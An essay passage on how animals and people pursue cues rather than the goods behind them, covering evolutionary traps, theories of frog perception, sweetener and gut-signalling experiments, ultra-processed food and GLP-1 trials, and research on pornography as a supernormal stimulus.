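Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih wrote in 2013 that a trap arises when the environment changes quickly and a cue that used to guide animals to good options now leads them to bad ones. The animal chooses something that lowers its survival or reproduction even though a better option is available. In a severe trap it prefers the worse option, and in a milder one it fails to tell the two apart. A trap can form when a bad option acquires an attractive cue, when a familiar option gets worse but looks the same, or when both happen.

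Traps and supernormal stimuli overlap but aren't the same. A sea turtle that eats a plastic bag as readily as a jellyfish is in a trap, even if the bag is no more attractive than the jellyfish. The rod shown to gull chicks is supernormal, but a chick that pecks at it for half a minute loses very little. Gwynne and Rentz's bottles were clearly a trap for the males that stayed on them. The evidence that the bottles were supernormal is weaker, because the beetles didn't have a female and a bottle side by side to choose from. A trap is defined by lost fitness, so we can't tell what an animal was after just from knowing that it was in one.

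These ideas are harder to apply to people. Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing criticised the practice in a 2010 article, *Amusing ourselves to death?* They point out that Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz developed the concept of the supernormal stimulus as part of a larger theory, in which a sign stimulus triggers a fixed piece of behaviour through an inborn releasing mechanism. Ethologists have since abandoned most of that theory, but writers on human behaviour still borrow the concept without accounting for the change. De Block and Du Laing also argue that exploiting a bias works differently in a species with culture, which limits the concept's use in the social sciences.

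Their historical objection is easier to answer. Exaggerated stimuli do increase responses in many animals, and generalisation offers an explanation to replace the original theory. The objection about culture is more serious. Every herring gull chick hatches ready to peck at much the same things, whereas people learn from each other to like coffee, chilli and particular styles of music, and pass on rules for resisting temptation. If someone finds a film more gripping than ordinary conversation, the cause may be an inborn response to faces, a learned taste for stories or both. To call the film supernormal in the gull's sense, a researcher would have to identify the natural stimulus, the response that evolved for it and the feature that the film exaggerates.

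### Specks, flies and food

The chick and the beetle raise the question of what an animal's brain represents when it responds to a cue, which philosophers have mostly argued about using frogs. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. A frog will snap at a pellet that moves in the right way, but it will starve among freshly killed flies because they keep still. The snap therefore depends on the cue rather than the good behind it. When the frog snaps, something in its brain represents the thing in front of it, but it isn't obvious whether it represents a fly, food or a moving speck.

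Millikan's answer is food, because snapping helped frogs only when food was there. The food needn't be a fly, since an edible beetle would do equally well. The advantage of this answer is that it explains why a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Its weakness is that the frog's eye can't detect nourishment, so the idea that the frog sees things as nourishing doesn't help scientists explain how it aims its tongue.

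Karen Neander started from that science and argued that the frog's visual system has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, and that its state represents them as small, dark and moving. The whole arrangement also has the function of getting food, but the eye contributes by picking out specks. If it picks out a pellet, it has worked perfectly, even though the frog gets no food. Neander's theory still allows for error. If a sick frog's visual system fires at a slow snail, it has misrepresented the snail. Millikan's theory would seem to count this broken system as correct if the snail happened to be good to eat, which favours Neander's theory as an account of vision. The drawback of her theory is that a healthy frog with a stomach full of pellets has made no mistake.

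Jerry Fodor, in *A Theory of Content* (1990), denied that evolution could settle the matter. Where frogs evolved, small, dark, moving things were nearly always edible. A frog that snapped at specks and a frog that snapped at food would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring, so selection could not have favoured one over the other. Elliott Sober had already described a toy that helps to answer Fodor. Balls of several sizes fall through layers of holes, and only the smallest, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy collects green balls, but it selects for smallness, because a small red ball would also get through. In the same way, food would have helped a frog whatever it looked like, while grit that looked like a fly would not. This is a good reply to Fodor, but it doesn't decide between Millikan and Neander, because selection also favoured eyes that responded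 to specks, which was how frogs got the food.

In his own theory, Fodor decides what a state is about by asking which responses depend on which others. The frog snaps at flies only because it snaps at specks. If it stopped responding to specks it would miss the flies too, but if all flies turned white it would still snap at specks. Fodor concluded that the state is about specks. But the frog responds to specks only because they cast a certain pattern on its retina, so by the same test, it seems, the state might equally be about the pattern. It would then hardly be about the outside world. Fodor had replies to this problem, but they rely on more than the comparison between flies and specks.

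Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. His 1986 paper *Misrepresentation* applies this to bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets guide them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into that water. One could say that the magnet inside the bacterium wrongly indicated safe water, or that it correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that nothing in so simple a creature would settle which description is right. An animal that learns is different, because it can keep finding new signs of the same thing. If it comes to recognise food by sight, then by smell, then by the sound of a cupboard door, the resulting internal states have no single sign in common, so it makes sense to say that they indicate food.

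By that standard, the frog's inborn response would remain undecided. Frogs and toads do learn a little. In experiments from 1960, toads stung by bumblebees afterwards refused both bumblebees and the harmless flies that look like them. The toads learned to avoid another appearance, but they didn't necessarily gain any way of thinking about food apart from its appearance.

Neander's answer is the most convincing account of what the frog sees, because it fits what the visual system can do. Millikan's answer explains why frogs snap at all. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the first that frogs want specks, or from the second that they want nourishment.

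### From seeing to wanting

A person can perceive something accurately and still not get what they want. The frog may not have separate states for perceiving and wanting. Millikan later coined the term "pushmi-pullyu" for representations that both describe a situation and direct an action. The frog's state would mean something like "food there" and "snap there" together. If nothing in the frog's brain represents a goal apart from the signal to snap, there is no further fact about what it wants.

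The theories about the frog's perception don't all carry over to desire. Millikan's carries over most directly, and gives the same result as Papineau's rule that a desire is for the effect selection favoured. Neander offered her argument as an account of perception, and it depends on what a sense organ can detect. A desire is not a detector, though one could ask a similar question about what makes an appetite subside, which might be a taste, a full stomach or a change in the blood. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that animals' basic desires are for whatever result reinforces their behaviour. If juice strengthened a rat's habit of pressing a lever, the rat wants juice. Experiments can then answer part of the question, because researchers can separate the taste from its effects on the body and see which of them strengthens the habit. Fodor's theory is about what concepts mean,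 so on his view a person whose desire involves the concept of food wants food, even if they recognise it by unreliable signs.

People have separate concepts for food, flies and specks because, in their model of the world, something can be one of these without being another. A person can learn that the dark thing on the plate is a pellet, predict that eating it will do no good, and leave it. So it makes sense to say that the person wanted food and had mistaken the pellet for it. But the model may not control every part of the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines have arrowheads pointing in different directions, and one line still looks longer even to people who have measured both. Similarly, a craving may persist in someone who knows exactly what its object lacks.

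Psychologists can test whether an animal's action depends on what it expects to get. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made the pellets repulsive by pairing them with an injection that caused nausea. When the rats could press again, with no pellets coming out, they pressed less than rats that had no aversion to the pellets. Apparently they had connected the lever with food they no longer wanted. The following year, Adams found that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses also pressed less once the pellets were repulsive, but rats trained with 500 kept pressing even though they would no longer eat the pellets, so their pressing was no longer evidence that they wanted them.

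## Sweeteners and ultra-processed food

Researchers can separate a cue from the good behind it more cleanly with food than with most other things people want. They can give an animal sweetness without energy by using artificial sweeteners, or energy without taste by feeding it through a stomach tube. They have done both with rats and mice, and have also fed people ultra-processed food for weeks to measure how much they eat.

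### Sweetness against cocaine

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose between a lever that sent a dose of cocaine into a vein and one that gave them 20 seconds at a spout of water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They preferred the saccharin lever by the second day, and in the end 94% of the rats preferred it to the cocaine lever.

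The researchers tried several ways of reversing this preference. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, made the rats wait up to 18 seconds for the saccharin, and increased the number of presses required for either reward from two to eight, which only made the rats favour saccharin more. Rats that had taken cocaine for six hours a day over several weeks, and had more than tripled their intake, also switched to saccharin. Thirst doesn't explain the result, because rats preferred cocaine to plain water, and hunger doesn't either, because they had as much ordinary food as they wanted in their home cages. The sweet taste was enough to attract them, even though saccharin provides no calories.

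Lenoir and colleagues' experiment doesn't test their suggestion that sweet drinks act as supernormal stimuli, because the rats never had a choice between an exaggerated sweetness and a natural one. The rats also preferred water with 4% ordinary sugar to cocaine. The researchers treated this as equal in potency to their saccharin solution, but it is only fairly sweet, since a ripe grape is about 16% sugar. The result may also not apply to primates. In earlier experiments, most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over food, even while losing a lot of weight, and in one study all the monkeys preferred the highest dose to a sucrose pellet.

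The rats' choices are also hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine is the brain's proxy for value. Lenoir and colleagues compared 18 earlier papers and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, far more than sweet drinks do. If rats chose whatever released the most dopamine, they would have chosen cocaine. Cocaine also activates stress pathways, which might have put the rats off, but those with long experience of the drug still preferred saccharin even though they no longer hesitated before taking cocaine.

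### What happens after the swallow

Lenoir's rats never had to choose between saccharin and sugar. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) tested whether nourishment can attract an animal that can't taste sweetness. They used mice without TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to detect sweetness. According to Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious*, these mice at first drank no more sugar water than plain water. After six days of sessions alternating between the two, they drank significantly more of the sugar water. When the researchers repeated the experiment with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, mice without TRPM5 developed no preference for it, although normal mice drank more of it than water.

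Sugar also raised dopamine in the mice that couldn't taste it, but sucralose didn't. In normal mice, the two raised dopamine equally, so energy added nothing measurable to the effect of taste. All the mice were short of food and water during these tests, which may have made energy more rewarding than usual. A later study, *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, trained similar mice with sugar on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other. They went to the sugar side 70% to 79% of the time. Mice that also lacked a group of cells in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates hunger, went there half the time, as they would by chance.

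Taste still affects how much animals eat. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, normal mice ate 16 kilocalories a day when given fatty food, and 18 when they could also eat chocolate. Mice without TRPM5, a protein that helps them detect sweet, bitter and savoury tastes, ate 13 in both cases. Because the protein affects all three tastes, sweetness may not account for the whole difference.

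Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, gave mice a choice that Lenoir's rats didn't have, between glucose and an artificial sweetener. The sweetener, acesulfame K, was at a strength that made the two equally attractive. The mice drank both at a similar rate at first, but within 48 hours they drank almost only the glucose. Mice that couldn't taste sweetness learned the same preference, so they must have detected the difference somewhere beyond the mouth.

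Tan and colleagues traced the preference for sugar over sweetener to the intestine. Glucose there activates fibres of the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brainstem, but the sweetener acesulfame K doesn't. When the researchers silenced the brainstem cells that receive this signal, mice still preferred sweet water to plain water but never came to prefer sugar to sweetener. In another experiment, they made these cells respond to a drug and added the drug to a grape drink that mice liked less than a much sweeter cherry one. The grape drink's share of what the mice drank rose from 18% to 61%, though it was no sweeter or more nourishing than before.

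Like the tongue, the gut detects a cue for energy rather than energy itself. Its cells respond to whatever the transporter protein SGLT1 carries across the intestinal wall. Mice also learned to prefer a modified form of glucose that the body can't use as fuel, but not fructose, which does contain energy. The gut's signal is a better proxy for nourishment than sweetness is, because fewer useless substances trigger it.

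The exact route of the signal is less certain. In the 2021 review *Learning of food preferences*, Hans-Rudolf Berthoud and colleagues note that in several studies animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. Fat has its own gut signal, according to *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*. It is also unsettled whether people's choices depend on these pathways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute reports that Charles Zuker, whose group did the work, believes people have essentially the same glucose pathway. An October 2026 review, *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children*, argues in effect that rodent experiments do not establish what determines a child's choice of food.

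### A chain of proxies

The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggests that animals need a sweet taste, even though the gut can recognise sugar, because digestion is slow. By the time an animal has absorbed a meal, it has done many other things, so it can't easily learn which action brought the benefit. In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022), Dayan describes the pleasure of a taste as a quick estimate of what the food will turn out to be worth. Later signals from the gut can cancel that estimate.

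The model borrows a technique from machine learning called potential-based shaping. Let *φ* be the estimate that taste provides, *r* the reward that comes when the gut has processed the food, and *V* the value the animal has learned to expect. At each moment the animal adjusts its expectations by an error, *δ*:

*δ* = *r* + (*φ*ₙₑₓₜ − *φ*ₙₒw) + (*V*ₙₑₓₜ − *V*ₙₒw)

When an animal first tries a food, *V* is zero. If the food is very sweet but has no nutritional value, *φ* jumps from 0 to 2 at the first taste, giving an immediate positive error of 2. When digestion ends, *φ* falls back to 0 and no reward arrives, giving an error of −2 that cancels the first. If the food is fairly sweet and fairly nourishing, *φ* rises by 1 at first, giving a positive error of 1. It later falls by 1 just as a reward of 1 arrives, so the later error is zero and the first is not cancelled. A nourishing food with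 no sweetness gives no error at first and a positive error of 2 later. In Dayan's simulation, the sweet food with no nutritional value becomes attractive very quickly and then loses all its value, while the nourishing food with no sweetness gains value slowly and ends up the most attractive.

Tan's mice behaved much like this, except that they never stopped preferring sweetener to water. Lenoir's rats fit less well, because they went on choosing saccharin for the whole 15 days of the main test. They drank at most 3 millilitres a day, which may be too little to learn from, but that wouldn't explain why many people have drunk diet cola for decades. Dayan acknowledges that the correction is imperfect. When animals receive nourishing and empty pellets less than two minutes apart, they often credit the wrong one. Someone who always drinks diet cola with a burger might credit the cola with the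 burger's energy.

Dayan also suggests that the gut's signal may be one more estimate. An animal gets no reward for eating from outside its body. Evolution has given it internal measures, such as its levels of nutrients and water, that used to predict something like how long it would live, and changes in these measures could serve as *r*. If so, food cues form a chain in which the look of a food predicts its taste, the taste predicts what will reach the gut, and the gut's response predicts a change in the body's reserves, which used to predict survival.

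Any link can fail while the others hold. Saccharin breaks the link between sweetness and glucose, and the modified glucose breaks the next one, between the gut's response and usable energy. Ordinary sugar preserves both, but in a person who already eats too much, the last link, between energy and benefit, fails because more energy no longer helps. Tan and colleagues propose developing sweeteners that would activate the gut pathway as well as the tongue, in order to reduce the craving for sugar. These sweeteners would not supply the energy that both responses evolved to find, which would be an advantage for a person who already has too much.

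### What people eat when the food is free

Human trials can't separate the components of food as neatly, so they compare whole diets, usually with the Nova classification, which sorts foods by how much industrial processing they have undergone. Its most processed group, ultra-processed food, consists of products manufactured from extracts and additives, including most breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced bread.

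In Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, 20 adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they wanted. The researchers matched the calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt offered on the two diets. People ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet, according to the review *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, and gained 0.9 kilograms. They lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet. The extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat in similar amounts, and hardly any came from protein.

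This looks like the effect of a supernormal stimulus, but participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* points out that the trial therefore failed to confirm the usual explanation, that manufacturers make food irresistibly tasty. People may be poor judges of small differences in pleasure, and a rating after a few bites may not capture what keeps someone eating. Still, anyone who attributes the 508 kilocalories to exaggerated taste has to explain why participants didn't rate the ultra-processed diet as more pleasant.

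People in the trial may instead have overeaten because they were trying to get enough protein. Slight differences in protein could explain as much as half of the extra calories, according to a report of the trial, *Small-scale trial is the first randomized, controlled research* (Progressive Charlestown, 2019). If someone eats until they have had 75 grams of protein, which supplies 300 kilocalories, they will eat 2,000 kilocalories in total when protein makes up 15% of the energy in their food, and about 2,140 when it makes up 14%. On this explanation, people overeat because their appetite follows something close to a real nutritional need and the food contains too little protein per calorie.

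Another possible explanation is speed, since people ate faster on the ultra-processed diet. Suppose that signals of fullness take ten minutes to stop a meal. A person who eats 30 grams a minute of food with 1.5 kilocalories per gram eats 450 kilocalories in that time. With softer and slightly denser food, at 35 grams a minute and 1.8 kilocalories per gram, they eat 630. Over three meals the difference is 540 kilocalories, about what Hall and colleagues found, although these numbers are invented. The person needn't want or enjoy the second food any more than the first to eat more of it before the signals of fullness take effect.

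A 2025 trial, *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested this directly. Participants spent 14 days on each of two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed but differed in texture, so that people ate one more slowly. They ate several hundred fewer kilocalories a day on the slower diet, as the 2026 review *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* describes, and the effect lasted all 14 days. The review concludes that texture may cause some of the harm that researchers attribute to processing. An 11-day trial from 2026, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, also used mostly ultra-processed meals in both diets and found that people didn't make up for the smaller intake later.

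*Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, a later analysis of the meals in Hall's trial, found, however, that people do show some sensitivity to calories when meals are rich in energy. This sensitivity was evidently too weak to prevent the weight gain.

The largest difference so far comes from one of the smallest trials, in which nine Japanese men ate 813.5 kilocalories a day more during a week of ultra-processed food than during a week without it. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* questions whether the gap would be as large in ordinary life, since the men knew which diet they were on and the diets differed in fibre. It also notes that the two menus in Hall's trial differed in more than processing, with ravioli on one and baked cod on the other. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes a trial of 43 young men in which energy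 intake didn't differ significantly between the diets. But the researchers assigned each man to an adequate or an excessive supply of calories, so the result is weaker evidence of how much people choose to eat.

The longest test is the UPDATE trial, which Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) report in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*. The researchers delivered all meals, snacks and drinks to the homes of 55 overweight adults in England, with ultra-processed food for eight weeks and minimally processed food for another eight. Both diets met the British government's nutritional advice and provided about 4,000 kilocalories a day, far more than most people need. People lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one.

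Most participants had been eating a lot of ultra-processed food before the trial, so those on the ultra-processed diet lost weight without giving up such food. The composition of the food evidently matters as well as the processing. The remaining gap in weight loss between the diets may be due to taste, packaging or energy density, which was still higher in the ultra-processed diet. The size of the gap is uncertain because participants lost less weight on whichever diet came second and followed it less closely. In the first eight weeks, the gap was 1.86 percentage points.

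### Fat, sugar and the comparison with drugs

Even if taste doesn't explain all the extra eating, some combinations of nutrients may be unusually attractive. Few natural foods are high in both fat and carbohydrate, but doughnuts, chocolate and crisps are. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (Cassidy and Tong, 2017) quotes Steven Pinker's example of strawberry cheesecake, which combines the sweetness of ripe fruit with the creaminess of nuts and meat.

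Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018) tested the combination in *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*. People in a brain scanner bid money for familiar snacks that contained mainly fat, mainly carbohydrate or both. The researchers had matched the snacks for calories and for how much people liked them, but people still bid more for those that combined fat with carbohydrate. These snacks also produced a stronger response in brain areas involved in reward. Participants estimated the energy in fatty foods more accurately than in the other two kinds, so accurate calorie estimates don't fully explain the higher bids for the combination.

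The result suggests that people can value a food more than they like it. One explanation is that fat and sugar each send a signal from the gut to the brain, which adds the two together. The participants had eaten such snacks many times, so they could have learned the value from experience, much as Tan's mice did. But they had also seen the snacks advertised and eaten them at parties, and the study can't separate these influences.

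Some researchers argue that ultra-processed foods act on the brain like addictive drugs, by triggering unusually large releases of dopamine. Valerie Darcey and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable and not significantly related to adiposity in humans*. They gave 50 young adults, from lean to severely obese, a milkshake high in fat and sugar, and measured dopamine with the scanning method that researchers use to study drugs. On average, the milkshake had no significant effect on dopamine. Dopamine seemed to rise in some people and fall in others, with no clear relation to body fat.

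Darcey and colleagues conclude that any dopamine response was probably too small for the method to detect and much smaller than the response to many addictive drugs. The scans would also miss a brief burst at the first sip. The study therefore counts against the claim that milkshakes flood the brain with dopamine, but it doesn't show that they leave dopamine unchanged. People could still want milkshakes strongly even if the response is small, since Lenoir's rats preferred saccharin to a drug that releases far more dopamine.

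### When a drug dulls appetite

Obesity drugs offer another way to study what people want, because they weaken appetite without changing the food on sale. GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and drugs such as semaglutide imitate it. In a 2017 trial, John Blundell and colleagues gave 30 people with obesity semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. On the drug, they ate about 24% less at test meals than on the placebo, reported fewer cravings and showed less preference for fatty food.

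The best evidence on shopping comes from *The No-Hunger Games* (Sylvia Hristakeva, Jura Liaukonyte and Leo Feler, 2025), which linked the purchase records of a large panel of American households to surveys about their use of GLP-1 drugs. Within six months of a member starting one of these drugs, a household's grocery spending fell by about 5%, and its spending at fast-food restaurants and coffee shops by about 8%. Spending on savoury snacks fell by about 10%, and spending on sweets and biscuits also fell sharply. Yogurt and fresh fruit were among the few things these households bought more of. About a third of users stopped taking the drug during the study. Their households' spending then returned to its level before the drug, with slightly more going on sweets and chocolate than at that time.

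The new shopping list may be healthier without being closer to what these people wanted all along. Perhaps they already preferred yogurt, but their appetite overrode that preference until the drug let them act on it. Braithwaite and Schwartz (2022), in *Misalignment of Reward Response With Healthful Behavior*, come close to this reading when they list appetite suppressants beside nicotine replacement as successful ways to counteract the brain's reward system, but they are concerned with public health rather than with what people want.

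The drug may instead have changed the preference. Cassidy and Tong describe experiments in which researchers briefly switched on hunger cells in the brains of mice before offering them food. The mice then worked harder for food and chose foods richer in calories. Turning hunger up didn't reveal what the mice had really preferred all along, so there is little reason to think that turning appetite down reveals that a person really prefers yogurt. Satiety hormones also have effects beyond food. Leptin, for example, makes animals less eager for cocaine or amphetamine.

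The purchases suggest a general loss of appetite more than the correction of one misleading cue, because households also spent less on bread, meat and eggs, which are nourishing by most standards. Semaglutide also often causes nausea, so people may avoid rich food because it makes them feel ill, as the rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment did. Household records can't show who ate what, or separate the drug's effects from those of a decision to live more healthily.

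Ainslie's test, which counts a goal as real if it outlasts temporary preferences, gives an odd result here. The taste for snacks returned when people stopped the drug, so the temporary preference was apparently the one for yogurt. The decision to start the drug may be better evidence of what people want than anything they bought while taking it, because they chose to want snacks less while their appetites were intact and they knew how snacks tasted. This doesn't show that they wanted nourishment, since many people take these drugs for their looks or on a doctor's advice. Stopping doesn't show that they missed the food either, because the drugs are expensive and have side effects.

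A GLP-1 drug such as semaglutide is also a proxy. A sweetener imitates an early sign that food is arriving, and the drug imitates a later sign that it has arrived, but neither supplies the food. People who take the drug are using a false later signal to protect themselves from the earlier ones.

### Sweetness, nourishment and a good meal

People who buy diet drinks know that the calories are missing, and many buy them for that reason. Knowing this doesn't remove their desire for sweetness, which is good evidence that they want it for itself, though not that they want as much of it as possible. Tan's mice abandoned one sweet drink for another that was no more attractive at first, so even a mouse's choice of sweet drink depends on more than taste.

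The body responds to glucose in the gut, to fat and perhaps to a shortage of protein, but no experiment discussed here found that it responds to nourishment as such. People can still want nourishment because they understand what food does, and choose their food accordingly. Dicken and colleagues report that fewer than 0.1% of British adults follow all the official dietary advice. But when the researchers paid for the food and delivered it, participants who returned food diaries reported sticking to the diets 85% to 91% of the time. Cost and effort, as well as appetite, must keep many people from eating diets they would be willing to follow.

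Most people would probably say they want a good meal, which includes taste, nourishment, convenience and how they feel afterwards. The UPDATE participants rated the two diets about equally overall. They thought the minimally processed food tasted worse and was more trouble to prepare, and ten people withdrew while on it, compared with none on the ultra-processed diet. But those who stayed found their cravings easier to control on the minimally processed diet. A system choosing meals for them would pick the ultra-processed ones if it went by taste ratings or withdrawals, but the minimally processed ones if it went by cravings or weight.

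## Pornography

Pornography lets people see and hear others having sex, which for most of human evolution was possible only when those others were nearby. The cue is the sight of a sexually available body, and the good behind it is a mate. A doughnut still provides energy, but a pornographic film doesn't provide a mate, who could bring several things that people might want for their own sake, including sexual pleasure, closeness and children.

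### What the supernormal claim amounts to

Writers on addiction often call online pornography a supernormal stimulus. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* (Love, Laier and colleagues, 2015) compares it to the large, colourful artificial eggs that birds preferred to their own. By 2025, *The impact of internet pornography addiction on brain function* could use the phrase without arguing for it. *Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?* (Park, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) makes the fullest case, stating that video arouses people more than other pornography or fantasy does, and that people find material more arousing when they choose it themselves. Online viewers who get bored can also click on new sexual images, which arouse people more than familiar ones do, perhaps because an interest in new mates helped men's ancestors to leave descendants.

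The claim that pornography is a supernormal stimulus can mean that it arouses people more than ordinary sexual cues do, that it replaces sex with partners, or that it harms its users. Each of these could be true without the others. For example, a mildly arousing film might replace a good deal of sex with partners because it takes so little effort to find.

Park and colleagues' evidence on arousal compares video with other pornography and new images with old ones. Neither comparison includes the natural stimulus, a real partner, as the comparison of the red rod with the gull's bill did. It is also unclear what pornography exaggerates, since the bodies on screen are human and mostly of fairly normal proportions. But our ancestors never encountered a new body every few seconds, so if anything about pornography is supernormal, it is probably the supply of novelty.

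Too much exposure can also weaken the response. Park and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Kinsey Institute researchers showed sexual videos to men from bars and bathhouses where such videos played constantly. Half of the men didn't get an erection. The researchers then offered more varied clips and let the men choose some of them, but a quarter still didn't respond normally. Park and colleagues treat this as early evidence of harm. It is also evidence against the idea that video has a fixed, superior power to arouse.

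### Monkeys that pay for a picture

Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005), in *Monkeys Pay Per View*, measured how much four male rhesus macaques valued pictures. Each thirsty monkey could look at either of two squares on a screen. One brought fruit juice, and the other brought juice and a photograph, usually of a monkey from the same colony, shown for less than a second. The researchers varied the amounts of juice to find the point at which the monkey chose the two squares equally often.

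The male monkeys gave up juice to see females' hindquarters and the faces of high-status monkeys. They looked at low-status faces only if they got extra juice. The difference in value was about 10% of the average amount of juice. Brightness, contrast, size and redness didn't explain the choices. The males generally valued female faces no more than male ones.

Deaner and colleagues think the monkeys gave up juice to get information. In the wild, a male who inspects a female's swollen hindquarters learns something about whether she is ready to mate, and one who watches a powerful rival learns when to keep away. Looking is useful there because it improves what the male does next. But a photograph shows only how a monkey looked at the time, and most of these animals could physically reach only a cagemate, so they learned very little from the pictures. The picture was a cue, and the good behind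 it was information about mates and rivals. Nothing suggests that the cue was supernormal, since these were ordinary photographs and the monkeys never had to choose between a picture and a live female.

The monkeys also looked longest at the hindquarters. They looked at high-status and low-status faces for about the same time, although they would give up juice to see the high-status faces but not the low-status ones. Viewing time alone would therefore not have shown their interest in status. Deaner and colleagues suggest that a long stare is risky among macaques because they take it as a threat.

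Scientific American's *What Monkeys Can Teach Us about Advertising* describes a human version of the test, in which people could accept a smaller cash reward in exchange for a brief look at a picture. People can know that a picture contains no information about any available mate and still want to see it. *Visual Sexual Stimuli—Cue or Reward?* (2016) gives the examples of erotic calendars and strip clubs, where customers pay to watch dancers they can't have sex with.

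### The signal and the picture

Neuroscientists use "cue" for a learned signal that a reward is coming, and they disagree about whether a sexual image is a cue or is itself the reward. *Visual Sexual Stimuli—Cue or Reward?* reviews 40 papers, of which nine treated images as cues, sixteen as rewards and fifteen as neither, with one paper in both of the first two groups. The article proposes that the answer depends on the setting. At home, a picture usually leads to masturbation and orgasm, which is the reward, but in a brain scanner nothing more can happen, so the picture itself has to be the reward.

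How to interpret a brain scan depends on whether a sexual picture is a signal of a reward or the reward itself. In Berridge and Robinson's theory, addiction increases the response to signals of a reward, while the response to the reward itself stays the same or weakens. A strong response to a sexual picture would therefore support the idea of addiction if the picture is a signal, but count against it if the picture is the reward.

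An experiment that Mateusz Gola and colleagues published in 2017 avoids the problem by adding a separate signal. On each trial, participants saw a symbol for either an erotic picture or money, then had to press a button quickly for a chance to get it. *Ventral Striatal Reactivity in Compulsive Sexual Behaviors* (Gola and Draps, 2018) reports the results for 28 men with compulsive sexual behaviour, who were seeking treatment for their pornography use, and 24 other men. The patients' ventral striatum responded more strongly than the other men's to the symbols for erotic pictures. The two groups didn't differ in their response to the pictures themselves, or to money or its symbols. Men who responded more to the erotic symbols than to the monetary ones also made more effort to see the pictures and watched more pornography each week.

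The natural interpretation is that these men's wanting had grown without a matching growth in liking. An earlier experiment points the same way. According to *Sex differences in compulsive sexual behavior disorder*, men with compulsive sexual behaviour reported more desire in response to explicit videos than other men did, but no more liking. The patients' brain response to the pictures was about as strong as anyone else's, and brain activity is an indirect measure of pleasure, so we can't conclude that the pictures disappointed them. The results suggest that the attraction was greater than the pleasure can explain, but they don't show that the men really wanted something else, such as a partner.

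The pattern may also be limited to people who already have a problem. Markert, Klein and colleagues (2021) gave a similar task to healthy men and found no relationship between the men's brain responses and the time they spent on pornography.

Kampa, Krikova and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent appetitive memory in problematic pornography users*, tested how long a signal stays attractive. They showed geometric shapes to 23 problematic users and 35 other users, all men. One shape usually preceded pornographic pictures that the participant had chosen as favourites. Other shapes preceded pictures of money or video games, and one preceded nothing. The researchers then stopped showing the pictures. A week later, still without pictures, the problematic users rated the pornography shape more positively, relative to the shape that had preceded nothing, than the other men did. The pornography shape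 also produced a stronger response in their skin and in a part of the brain that evaluates rewards.

Kampa and colleagues conclude that problematic pornography use is a behavioural addiction. They registered their plans in advance, but recruited fewer problematic users than intended and later added brain regions to the analysis. Some of the results also suggest a more general sensitivity to reward. While the men were learning what the shapes meant, the problematic users' ventral striatum responded more strongly than the other men's to all three signals, including those for money and games. A week later, their skin also still responded more to the money shape.

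A geometric shape has no sexual features, so its attraction must have come from learning. If the men thought the pictures might return, their response was reasonable, but if they knew that no pictures were coming, the attraction had continued after the reason for it was gone. The researchers asked the men what they expected but didn't report the answers in the paper.

### Whether pictures displace partners

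In a 1989 study by Douglas Kenrick and colleagues, men who had looked at nude centrefolds reported less love for their partners and less sexual attraction to them than men who had looked at abstract art, according to In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships*. The study involved just 63 men. Rhonda Balzarini's group later ran three trials with ten times as many participants and found no difference, according to IFLScience.

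Balzarini told PsyPost (2017) that the small original sample may have exaggerated the effect, which could be tiny or absent. Kenrick had advised the group on materials and procedure, so careless copying probably doesn't explain the different result. IFLScience suggests that men may now respond differently because pornography has become much more common since the 1980s. If so, the original finding might have been true of men in 1989 without being true of men today.

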